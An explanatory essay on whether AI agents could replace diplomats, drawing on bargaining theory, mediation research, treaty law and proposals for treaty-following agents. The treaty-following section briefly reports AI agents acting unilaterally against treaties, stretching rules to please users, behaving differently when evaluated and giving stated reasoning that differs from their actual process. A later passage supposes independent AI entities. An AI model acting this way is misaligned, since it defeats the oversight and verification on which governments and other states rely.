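# Could AI agents make diplomacy unnecessary, and would AI concentrate strategic control in a few hands?

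## What diplomacy does and two ways AI might end the need for it

Diplomacy is the conduct of relations between states by authorised representatives. Traditionally, these are human officials who work through embassies, envoys, conferences and treaties. People often conflate two predictions about how AI could change this work. The first is that AI systems could do what diplomats do. The second is that whoever leads in AI could become powerful enough to impose terms instead of negotiating. These predictions depend on different facts, and either could prove true without the other.

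### The work of a diplomatic mission

Peoples who wanted something from each other besides conquest have protected envoys since antiquity. Eileen Denza (2009), in an introductory note on diplomatic law for the United Nations, follows the practice from the ancient Greek cities and the states of ancient India to the permanent embassies that European rulers accepted as normal by 1648. The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) now governs the subject, and almost every state in the world has joined it. Article 3 contains five functions of a diplomatic mission, after the words "inter alia", which leave the list open:

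- Representing the sending state in the receiving state. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The ambassador stood in for his government, so a warning to him was a warning to Berlin. James Fearon (1995), a political scientist, recounts the episode in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.
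- Protecting the interests of the sending state and its nationals. An embassy may find a lawyer for a citizen under arrest. Sometimes a third country has to help: when Iran held the staff of the American embassy in Tehran for over a year, Algeria brokered their release.
- Negotiating with the host government. Robert Livingston, the American minister in Paris, and the envoy James Monroe negotiated the purchase of Louisiana from France in 1803.
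- Finding out, by lawful means, what is happening in the host country, and reporting it. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, began to report on 26 July 1914 that Britain might join France and Russia in a war.
- Promoting friendly relations and developing economic, cultural and scientific ties, for instance through a trade office or a student exchange.

Denza observes that these basic functions have stayed the same even though the means of setting up embassies and communicating with them have changed radically. New technology has caused friction. Probably the most controversial question at the 1961 conference was whether an embassy could run its own wireless transmitter. Only technologically advanced states operated them, and other governments feared propaganda broadcasts from buildings their police could not enter. The delegates agreed to require the host state's consent.

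### AI agents, frontier models and compute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without a person's approval at each step. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A chatbot can draft a diplomatic note on request, while an agent could also send it, read the reply and revise the offer.

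In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) find no universally accepted definition of an AI agent. They grade how agentic a system is by the complexity of its goals and surroundings, how independently it carries out tasks and how well it adapts. They also stress that people still set the broad goals of today's agents. In this respect, agents resemble ambassadors, who also work under instructions.

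The term "frontier model" is contested, but it most often means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions, some based on dangerous capabilities and others on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments that write rules for large models often set a compute threshold, because they can count the arithmetic operations used in training. Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model. Such a model is usually called an open-weight model, as in the glossary of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

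### Why states bargain

Both predictions concern negotiation most directly, and Fearon's article gives the standard account of why states have anything to negotiate about. He asked why states fight, when both sides know beforehand that war is costly, instead of agreeing on something like the outcome the war would produce.

Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A would accept any share of 50 or more, and B would let A have up to 70, since that leaves B 30. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

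Fearon calls this set of settlements the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, *p* is A's chance of victory and *c* is each side's cost of war, the range runs from *p* − *c*(A) to *p* + *c*(B). Its width, 20 in the example, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a deal lets the states divide what war would have destroyed.

The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently, and that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a certain outcome of the same average value. It also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that war has costs for both. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state with little to gain from victory counts as having high costs even if it would lose few soldiers.

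The deal could fall anywhere in this range. If A knows B's position exactly and can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, it asks for 70. B would much rather concede 50. Negotiators therefore have to find a deal that both sides prefer to war while also competing over who gains more from it, and that competition makes the deal harder to find.

### Why war happens anyway

Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or only 2. If the cost is 2, B would fight rather than let A have more than 62, so A could avoid war by demanding 62. But if A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the cost is 10, demanding 70 gives it an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65. Since that is more than 62, a perfectly rational A accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

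B cannot solve this by talking, because it has private information about its costs and a motive to misrepresent it. If its costs are 10, it has a reason to claim that they are 2, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in this simple setting, announcements that require no sacrifice leave the risk of war unchanged. To be believed, B must do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home, and those steps can make war more likely. In July 1914 German leaders received the Russian warning and gave it little weight. Their secretary of state, Jagow, had already cabled Lichnowsky to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The channel between the two governments worked, and a quicker or more accurate one would not have removed Russia's motive to bluff.

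Bargaining can also fail when neither side has any secrets. A commitment problem arises when one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The two states face the same problem if the advantage of striking first is large enough. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A could get 75 − 10 = 65 by attacking and will accept no less. B could get 55 − 10 = 45 by attacking, so it will let A have no more than 55. No split satisfies both, although they would both prefer any split between 50 and 70 to a war in which they attacked at the same time. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common, and thinks that first-strike advantages do harm mainly by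 narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept.

A similar problem arises when territory is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because it expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. A state that expects to become weaker relative to a rival can also be tempted to fight before that happens.

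The last of Fearon's three reasons is that some prizes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. If either A or B must have the entire province, the loser gets nothing and does better by fighting. Fearon finds this explanation less compelling than the others, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. A could take the province and pay B 40, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40. President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Robert Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A lottery that gives A the province with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war, but whoever loses the draw then holds nothing and has a reason to fight.

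Fearon's model sets aside leaders whose biases mislead them and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens suffer the losses, though he thought both important in practice. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular war happened is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. This is a fair objection to using the theory to forecast wars, but it doesn't undermine the more basic point that states have something to negotiate about because fighting would harm them both.

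### Automation: replacing the diplomats

One way AI might end the need for diplomacy is by automating it. AI agents would read the cables, write the notes and make the offers, so governments would no longer need people for the work.

Automation by itself doesn't change any of the numbers in the example. A would still win a war with probability 0.6, each side would still lose 10 by fighting, and the range of acceptable deals would still run from 50 to 70. A superb negotiator for A, human or machine, might move the deal from 55 to 68, but could not get 71 without changing what B expects from a war or deceiving B about it. Agents that understand the other side better might also lower the risk of war that comes from private information. They would do much less about commitment problems, which do not come from a lack of information.

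It matters whether "diplomacy" means a profession or a function. If two AI agents negotiate for two states, they replace the diplomats, but the function remains, because the states still have conflicting interests, each can still refuse a deal, and the agents represent them to each other. The contest between states continues even in the extreme case that Michael Mazarr (2026) describes in *AI as Strategist*, where AI models guide national strategy and compete mostly against other models, so fast that human leaders may only be able to watch.

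The law currently restricts who can hold diplomatic posts more than who or what can do the work. Article 3 assigns diplomatic functions to a mission, but the articles on appointments concern persons: the host state must approve the sending state's proposed head of mission, diplomatic staff should in principle have the sending state's nationality, and the host may declare any of them *persona non grata*. A government could therefore let an AI agent do most of the negotiating behind a human ambassador, but it could not easily accredit the agent as the ambassador.

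A little experimental evidence suggests that being able to communicate matters even when no human is playing. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a passive opponent was the best outcome, mutual restraint came next, and any attack ended the game. Without messages, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in war. When the agents could post non-binding public messages, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent.

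However, nearly all the wars in both versions broke out in the first round, before either agent could have read a message. The drop in wars therefore seems to come more from the prospect of communication, or from its mention in the instructions, than from anything the agents told each other. Chupilkin warns against applying the results to states.

### Dominance: no longer needing a deal

The other route is dominance, in which one side no longer needs the other's agreement. The table below shows how dominance changes the numbers. The prize is again 100, and war always reduces B's payoff by 10.

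| A's chance of winning | A's cost of war | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | none |

The bargaining range vanishes only in the bottom row, where A is certain to win and war costs it nothing. A has no reason to accept less than everything, and B gains nothing by resisting. Fearon's theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that war costs both sides something. The two middle rows matter for judging claims about AI because A would still have a reason to bargain if a technology made its victory certain but costly, or made war costless for A but left the outcome in doubt.

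Writers who expect AI to bring dominance often have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals combined. The corresponding political condition is strategic control, the power to settle the matters other states care about most without their consent. Strategic control need not extend to every issue, because whether force is worth the effort depends on the stakes. A state that could take a province with very little effort might still find it easier to negotiate fishing quotas than to send in the navy. It would also still need to tell other states what it wanted from them and help its citizens abroad with problems such as lost passports.

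Denza's history has a partial precedent. She writes that the inviolability of envoys became less important with the rise of Rome and later of Byzantium, because both empires were "intent on subjugation rather than co-existence". Her point is only about the protection of envoys, and both empires kept negotiating with Persia, which neither could subdue without unacceptable losses.

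## The case that AI agents could do the diplomat's work

People who expect AI agents to take over diplomatic work disagree about how much. Some expect only that agents will let a small delegation do the work of a large one, while others expect agents to negotiate treaties.

### From a bigger staff to a machine negotiator

Tono Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who covers AI governance, argues for the modest view in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. He starts from the familiar problem that a delegate can sit in only one meeting at a time. Meanwhile, a parallel session starts, someone circulates a revised draft, officials in the delegate's capital want urgent analysis, and a think tank publishes a report that contradicts it.

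He proposes a team of agents that work without waiting for a prompt. One reads publications and statements in several languages and delivers a briefing at seven each morning. Another summarises meetings and records who took which position. A third writes first drafts in the conventions of diplomatic language, where "took note of" is neutral and "welcomed" implies endorsement. A fourth coordinates the others. The agents also retain knowledge that diplomats take with them when they change posts every three or four years, so a newcomer could ask an agent what the country's position was on the last draft.

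With such a team, Pérez-Hernández writes, three diplomats can do work that used to require fifteen. The ratio is his own judgement, and he cites no trial that measured it. He would still leave much of the work to people. In his view, an agent can report what every delegation said but not what it meant or left unsaid, and a person must still answer for an analysis that turns out to be wrong.

*Automatic Diplomatic* (Selva-Radov, 2023) adapts the scale used to grade self-driving cars, which helps show how much further AI would have to go to meet the strong view. At level 1, AI helps human diplomats on request. At level 2, it handles bounded tasks, such as negotiating a prisoner exchange. At level 3, it chooses among options that people have set, such as whether to expel diplomats or impose sanctions after an incursion by surveillance aircraft. At level 4, it handles all peacetime diplomacy,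 and at level 5 it also decides whether to declare war. Pérez-Hernández's agents take more initiative than level 1 requires, but they don't settle anything themselves.

In *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, a USC Center on Public Diplomacy blog post, two academics ask whether AI might negotiate the next peace treaties in place of diplomats. They imagine a system that studies the whole record of politics, history, psychology and past conflicts to learn how people have reached compromises, and then bargains on a country's behalf. Their answer is no, and they expect "augmented diplomacy", in which AI assists and people decide. The case for replacing diplomats therefore needs other support, and the best comes from particular things that an agent might do better than a human negotiator.

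### Finding better trades

One of these is search. Most negotiations cover several issues, and the parties rarely care about them all equally. Suppose states A and B dispute a strip of borderland and the water of a shared river. Each divides 100 points between the two issues. A puts 80 on the strip and 20 on the water, while B puts 30 on the strip and 70 on the water.

| Settlement | A's points | B's points |
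|---|---|---|
| A takes the water, B takes the strip | 20 | 30 |
| They split both issues in half | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the strip, B takes the water | 80 | 70 |

Splitting everything in half looks fair but wastes a third of the available value. A good trade can even determine whether a deal is possible. If each state could get 60 by walking away, dividing both issues in the same proportion would never work, because the two scores would always add up to 100 and the states need 120 between them. The trade in the bottom row gives each state at least 60.

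That trade is easy to find, but ten issues with five possible terms each make 9,765,625 packages, and a package's value may not be the sum of the values of its terms, since a port can be worth little without the railway that serves it. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) concludes that negotiations of this kind almost always need a mediator to search for outcomes that benefit both sides. The mediator asks each party what it would give for a particular package, runs its search, and asks again, until it reaches a package that neither side could improve on except at the other's expense. The parties don't have to state all their preferences at the start, which should appeal to governments that are unwilling to do so.

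Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediators in a simulated consumer dispute. Volunteers played an online seller, and an AI played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, apologies, and the hostile reviews they had posted about each other. Some disputes had no mediator, some had another volunteer as mediator, and some had an AI mediator that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The AI mediators suggested significantly more trade-offs than the human ones and were better at reducing negative emotion. They also seemed to produce better deals where the two sides' priorities left more room for trades, but that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment shows little about how AI would compare with an experienced envoy.

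The study suggests that an agent's search for a deal is limited by how well people know their own priorities. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, with a cash bonus for winning the ones that mattered most. When Hale and Gratch asked for the priorities again afterwards, the two rankings correlated only moderately, at 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. If one person's priorities over a jersey shift that much within a single session, a cabinet's priorities over a peace settlement are unlikely to stay fixed. An agent can test ten million packages quickly, but someone has to tell it what they are worth, and ministers often don't know that until they see an offer.

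### Confiding in a neutral machine

The mediators in the jersey dispute could see both sides' points. States hide theirs because, as Fearon argued, each gains by appearing more willing to fight than it is. A neutral AI mediator might overcome this problem if both sides told it their limits and it revealed neither. In the province example, where A's limit is 50 and B's is 70, it could propose 60 without either side learning how much further the other would have gone.

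Parts of such a mediator already exist. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an agent interviews each party separately, in eight phases, about its preferences, priorities and boundaries. Its instructions forbid it from suggesting outcomes, and a second agent reviews each message before the person sees it. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale AI risks, lists mediation tools among its remedies, for two countries that would both gain from a treaty but cannot agree on terms. It also notes a tension between fairness and success. The terms both sides are most likely to sign may favour whichever side is more willing to walk away.

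Agents might also settle arguments about who would win a war. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will then accept no less than 70 and B will concede no more than 50, so they have no deal. If both put A's chance at 0.6, they could settle anywhere in the earlier range of 50 to 70. Selva-Radov imagines India using AI to forecast the outcome of a war over Kashmir and showing the result to Pakistan, which checks it with its own system and makes concessions. But Selva-Radov also argues in the same essay that uncertainty deters attackers, and that a government able to predict its rivals' reactions could strike when retaliation would be weakest. China, for example, might work out how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, which American commitments leave deliberately vague.

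Some governments may prefer to infer a rival's limits rather than ask about them. Gerald McMahon, in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), expects officials to rehearse negotiations against avatars of their counterparts, which developers would build from speeches, writings, emails and phone calls. He also expects the counterparts to respond. Better prediction would give all leaders a reason to make themselves harder to predict, which they could do by restricting access to data about themselves, adding noise to the public record or accepting small losses to mislead the model.

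The more direct remedy is to make the agents honest. Meta's developers made Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, largely truthful by penalising it when its moves did not match its stated intentions. Selva-Radov suggests that states could agree on a similar mechanism for their diplomatic agents and inspect one another's systems regularly. However, states would still have a motive to lie, and an honest agent will pass on a false figure if its government has given it one.

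### What no mediator can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how much damage that motive does. They studied the simplest possible negotiation: one person owns an object, another may want to buy it, and each knows only what it is worth to himself. An ideal mediator would meet four requirements:

- The sale goes through whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
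- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Each party does best by reporting its true valuation, as long as the other does too.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

The theorem is that no mediator can meet all four if the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and each valuation could fall anywhere in its range. The proof assumes that the valuations are independent of each other and that neither party minds risk.

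A cleverer mediator would not help, because the proof already covers a mediator of unlimited cleverness. Whatever bargaining process two people might use, a mediator could ask each for their valuation in confidence, work out how they would have bargained, and impose the same outcome. Economists call this the revelation principle. Because of it, any limit on what a perfect mediator can achieve with confidential reports also applies to every other way of bargaining.

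Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The parties name their prices at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A seller who values the object at 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48. They fail to trade, although a price of 50 would have left each of them 10 better off. Under these rules, a sale happens only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules produce greater total gains on average. An outsider could pay both sides to reveal their true valuations, but the subsidy would have to average at least 16.7 per negotiation, which equals the average gain if every worthwhile trade took place.

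This is a serious objection to the idea that AI mediation could secure every worthwhile deal, but it leaves much room for improvement. In the example, the best rules complete only 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but those trades account for 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the trades that fail are those with the smallest gains. Real negotiators may fall well short of 84 per cent, and if they do, a good mediator could still help them.

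The theorem also applies only when the parties cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In the province example they can be sure, because B would rather let A have 60 than fight, whether war would cost it 10 or 2. A mediator could propose 60 without asking B anything. But A might refuse to use the mediator, since it would get 65 on average by demanding 70 and risking a war. No mediator could promise A that much and also guarantee peace, because B would always claim that its cost was 2. A strong state may therefore reject mediation even when it would certainly prevent a war.

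Economists have found other ways around the theorem. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if changes in their wealth have a large enough effect on how much they value the object. Risk aversion could help in diplomacy, because a government that dreads a breakdown in talks has less reason to exaggerate. Another paper titled *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites earlier work in which an uninformed third party covers the shortfall when the expected gains are large. A rich ally could do something similar by paying both sides to sign a peace agreement.

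Adding issues, on the other hand, gives each side more to conceal. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the model from one asset to two, and already needs three numbers to describe what each party privately knows. Large packages make machine search attractive, but they also give negotiators more opportunities to mislead the machine.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

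Neither search nor mediation does much about commitment problems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a remedy for states that increasingly act through AI agents. Governments would build the agents to follow instructions except those that would breach a designated treaty. A state would find it harder to break a treaty if the agents running its logistics, intelligence and cyber operations all refused to carry out the breach.

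Finland's dilemma in 1939 shows the appeal of limiting what military systems can do. Finland would have had less to fear from ceding its islands to the Soviet Union if the systems that moved and supplied Soviet forces had been unable to support an attack on the mainland from those islands, and if Stalin had had no other way to launch one from there.

The article describes one way such an agent could work. Suppose that a treaty forbids attacks on power grids, and an official orders an agent to break into the control network of a foreign dam. Before acting, the agent would reason in writing through these steps:

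1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its own plan for reaching it.
2. It finds the provision that the operation might breach and considers the plausible readings. The dam may count as part of the grid if it generates electricity.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty has set up.
4. It estimates how likely the operation is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
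5. It goes ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

A full legal review before every action would be expensive, so the article suggests shortcuts such as storing the reasoning from similar cases. AI models already have some of the legal skill needed. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, the scores ranged from average to superior, and some were nearly perfect. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law but had not used it to reach their own answers.

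Automating a state's conduct without some such constraint would give other states less reason to trust its promises, even if its leaders meant to keep them. An official ordered to violate a treaty may refuse on principle, leak the order to a newspaper or worry about prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government has none of these reasons to hesitate, and experiments have found that machine agents comply with requests to cheat much more often than people do. Such an agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation.

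Treaty-following agents reverse this effect only if the other side can check them, and it would have a good deal to check:

- The agents in use are the ones that the inspectors examined, with the same instructions and treaty text, and they stay that way after the inspectors leave.
- No department sends forbidden work to agents outside the arrangement, or to human staff.
- The agents do not stretch the treaty in their own government's favour. Training that rewards models for pleasing users can push them towards the reading their user prefers.
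- The agents behave in use as they did under test. Some models have adjusted their behaviour when they recognised that someone was evaluating them.

Reading the agents' written reasoning would not settle these questions, because a model's stated reasons often differ from the process that produced its answer. The article considers a more practical standard, in which the parties test the agents on many cases until both accept the results. People assess human judges in much the same way, by whether they decide similar cases consistently. Such testing could settle how an agent interprets the treaty, but it would not show that the tested agent is the one running in a military data centre.

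To establish that, inspectors might need access to the most secret computers a state owns, which could undercut the article's hope that treaty-following agents would require less intrusive inspections than ordinary arms control. Selva-Radov mentions a possible aid to inspection in zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Without some such check, a rival would have only the state's word that the agents were running, and the agents were wanted because the state's word was not enough. Even a perfect check would only show what was running at the time. A government that could retrain its agents or replace them with soldiers could still change its mind, although a rival watching closely might get some warning.

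### An objective strategist or an independent power

The most ambitious hopes for AI in statecraft come from Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024), a former American secretary of state and two former technology executives, in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe AI as "immune to fear and favor" and see in it "a new possibility of objectivity in strategic decision-making" (full text reposted by Eric Vandenbroeck). They hope AI will find solutions that are best for the whole world, over a longer horizon than people can manage, and so align competing interests. They also think people may readily accept a machine's impartiality in security matters, just as a couple in a bitter divorce can see that they need a mediator.

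The essay is much less confident than these passages suggest on their own. It argues that objectivity should preserve human subjectivity, which it considers essential to using force responsibly. It warns that people who let machines solve their worst problems could give them too much power, or could lose faith in themselves on learning that peace had been possible all along. It also expresses doubt that a machine that cannot feel pain would know when to stop fighting.

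Objectivity would help with the causes of war that Fearon left out of his model, such as leaders who misjudge the odds because they are proud or afraid. It would help less with private information and commitment problems, since the states in his model already reason objectively and still fight. An objective adviser working for A would also still recommend a bluff if bluffing served A's interests.

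Kissinger and colleagues also consider AI as a diplomatic actor. They expect shared norms to provide some stability as long as the major actors are human, even if AI advises them. If AI became "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", they think the balance of power would give way to "a new, uncharted disequilibrium". They do not claim to know how such entities would behave. The machines might never go to war and instead transfer carefully calculated portions of territory, the kind of bargain Fearon's states would strike if nothing prevented it. Or the machines might pursue some outcome with little regard for individual lives and draw people into long wars of attrition.

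An independent AI would go beyond level 5 on Selva-Radov's scale, because a level 5 system still pursues an objective that a state has given it. An AI with its own aims would not be acting for someone else, as a diplomat does. States would have to negotiate with it as another party, and they would need representatives to do so.

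## The case that diplomacy needs people who can answer for it

People who expect AI to assist diplomats without replacing them usually accept that agents will do much of the work, but they think a person must still decide and answer for the result. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, who relies on an AI assistant he assembled himself, said in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026) that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability". He was talking to engineers about anyone in authority, not about treaties in particular. Esmeralda Kazia, a former Albanian cyber-security official, applied the same idea to relations between states. She argued that no AI can face a country's own people or its allies and take responsibility for what the government decided, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *AI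 cannot bear responsibility for national security decisions, Albanian expert says* (2026).

In *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, the Indian columnist C. Raja Mohan expects that a delegation of five with good AI could match the analysis and drafting of a mission of fifty. He wants diplomats to spend the time they save on judgement and relationships, because he thinks AI cannot replace empathy, trust-building and persuasion.

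Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat, is more guarded about how long this will last. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, he writes that AI will likely not replace the human core of diplomacy "in the short term" but could reduce foreign ministries to "a bare minimum" of staff within fifteen to twenty years. He expects negotiation to be the hardest function to replace entirely, because it requires subject knowledge, languages, inventiveness and the ability to spot deceit, as well as talks with one's own side. Most of these are skills, and AI may acquire them. A lasting case for human diplomats therefore has to show that something would still be missing even if AI had those skills.

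### Who may bind a state

Legal authority is one possible reason diplomacy needs people. Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), "a person" can adopt a treaty's text or consent to the treaty for a state by producing full powers, a document in which the government designates someone to act for it. States can also dispense with the document by practice. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need one. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with their host country without one, but their post alone does not entitle them to consent to it. Hutchinson, in *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention*, repeats an earlier observation that no other article of the convention connects treaties with the actions of human beings. He considers the article fundamental because states can act only through human beings.

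One reply is that states wrote this rule and can change it. A parliament could pass a statute authorising a particular AI agent to conclude fisheries agreements within fixed limits. That would stretch existing ideas of delegation, since the common law of agency, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes it, concerns one person who lets another person change his legal relations. But legislators could draw on earlier work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites legal scholarship dating back to at least 1992 on whether AI systems could be legal persons or make binding contracts.

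A statute in one country would not oblige any other government to accept the agent's signature unless that government agreed, and the convention seems to leave room for such an agreement. Article 11 lists signature and ratification among the ways of consenting to a treaty, and adds "any other means if so agreed". Two foreign ministers could perhaps sign a treaty that binds both countries to the fishing quotas their agents settle each spring. Under Article 8, a state can also confirm afterwards what an unauthorised person did in its name, and it might be able to do the same for an agent.

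Even without such devices, a minister could sign what two AI agents had negotiated, because Article 7 does not restrict who does the bargaining before a text is ready. This would fit the view of Koropatva and Vasylyshyna, who in *Issue of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Conclusion of Treaties* (2025) treat AI as a tool of the state with no legal personality and want people to stay in command of it.

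Legal authority is therefore a weak barrier. Accountability is a stronger one, because even with a statute, someone would have to choose the agent's limits in advance, and voters or a parliament could hold that person responsible for a bad treaty. A more intelligent agent would not change this, since it would still have no office to lose. However, ministers already answer for thousands of officials whose cables they never read, and one minister could answer for thousands of agents in the same way, so Balakrishnan's principle is compatible with an embassy that has almost no human staff.

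It demands more if accountability includes "personal understanding", which he also thinks nobody can outsource. A minister can resign over a clause her agent gave up, but she can't defend the concession unless she can explain why the agent made it. How much she can responsibly delegate then depends on how much she can follow, so clearer explanations from the agent would let her delegate more. Balakrishnan joked that he dreams of having his agent answer supplementary questions in Parliament, though he wasn't sure this would be legal.

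### Getting the deal accepted at home

Parliaments also matter because many deals need their approval. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other and also have to win over people at home, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that a side could get approved at home its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

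In the province example, the two governments could settle on any share for A between 50 and 70. If A's parliament will reject any share below 58 and B's will reject any share above 64, the range shrinks to between 58 and 64. If A's parliament instead insists on at least 66, no treaty can pass both parliaments, even though both governments would prefer many possible treaties to war.

Leaders may also sign a deal in good faith and then fail to deliver it, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one country or the other blocked them.

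AI could help a lot with this. As Putnam notes, negotiators who knew both win-sets for certain would never propose a deal that would fail. An agent that could predict the votes in two legislatures might come close to that certainty. But when A's parliament insists on 66 and B's on 64, the governments would learn from a perfect forecast only that they have no deal. To get one, somebody has to change what people at home will accept.

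Politicians managed that at the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 per cent of national product, Japan to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Officials around the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry, a coalition partner and the banks. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press them harder over oil imports.

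An agent might have designed the Bonn package and even suggested Schmidt's pose. But the pose needed a chancellor whose colleagues would accept that foreigners had left him little choice. Who proposes a deal can matter too. Political scientists debate whether only a hawk such as Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, on the theory that critics would have suspected a dove of giving too much away. *The Ratification Premium* argues that dovish presidents can overcome this handicap, for instance by making deals with other elites. Either way, the leader relies on a reputation or alliances, and an agent would have to rely on someone else's.

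A state could abolish the formal vote on treaties, just as it could change the rules on who signs them. It would still need ratification in Putnam's sense, which includes informal consent from any group whose cooperation a deal needs. Labour unions that refuse to go along with an austerity programme, for example, in effect reject their government's agreement with the International Monetary Fund, whatever the constitution provides. AI cannot remove this constraint while people can still withhold their cooperation. But the constraint protects the work of politicians more than that of ambassadors. Robert Strauss, the American trade representative during the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, said he had spent as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

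### Signals that cost something

Domestic politics can also make a leader's word more believable abroad, because breaking a public pledge can hurt the leader at home. Without that risk, a bluffing state could make the same pledge as easily as a determined one.

Suppose war would do B damage equivalent to 10, so that B would let A have up to 70 to avoid it, and B's president promises on television never to concede more than 62. If breaking the promise would do B harm equivalent to 8, conceding 70 would leave B with 30 − 8 = 22, which is less than the 30 it expects from war. The promise has moved B's real limit to 62, and A has good reason to believe it. Such promises can also cause a war. If A's leader has promised voters at least 65 and would lose 15 by accepting less, there is no longer a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

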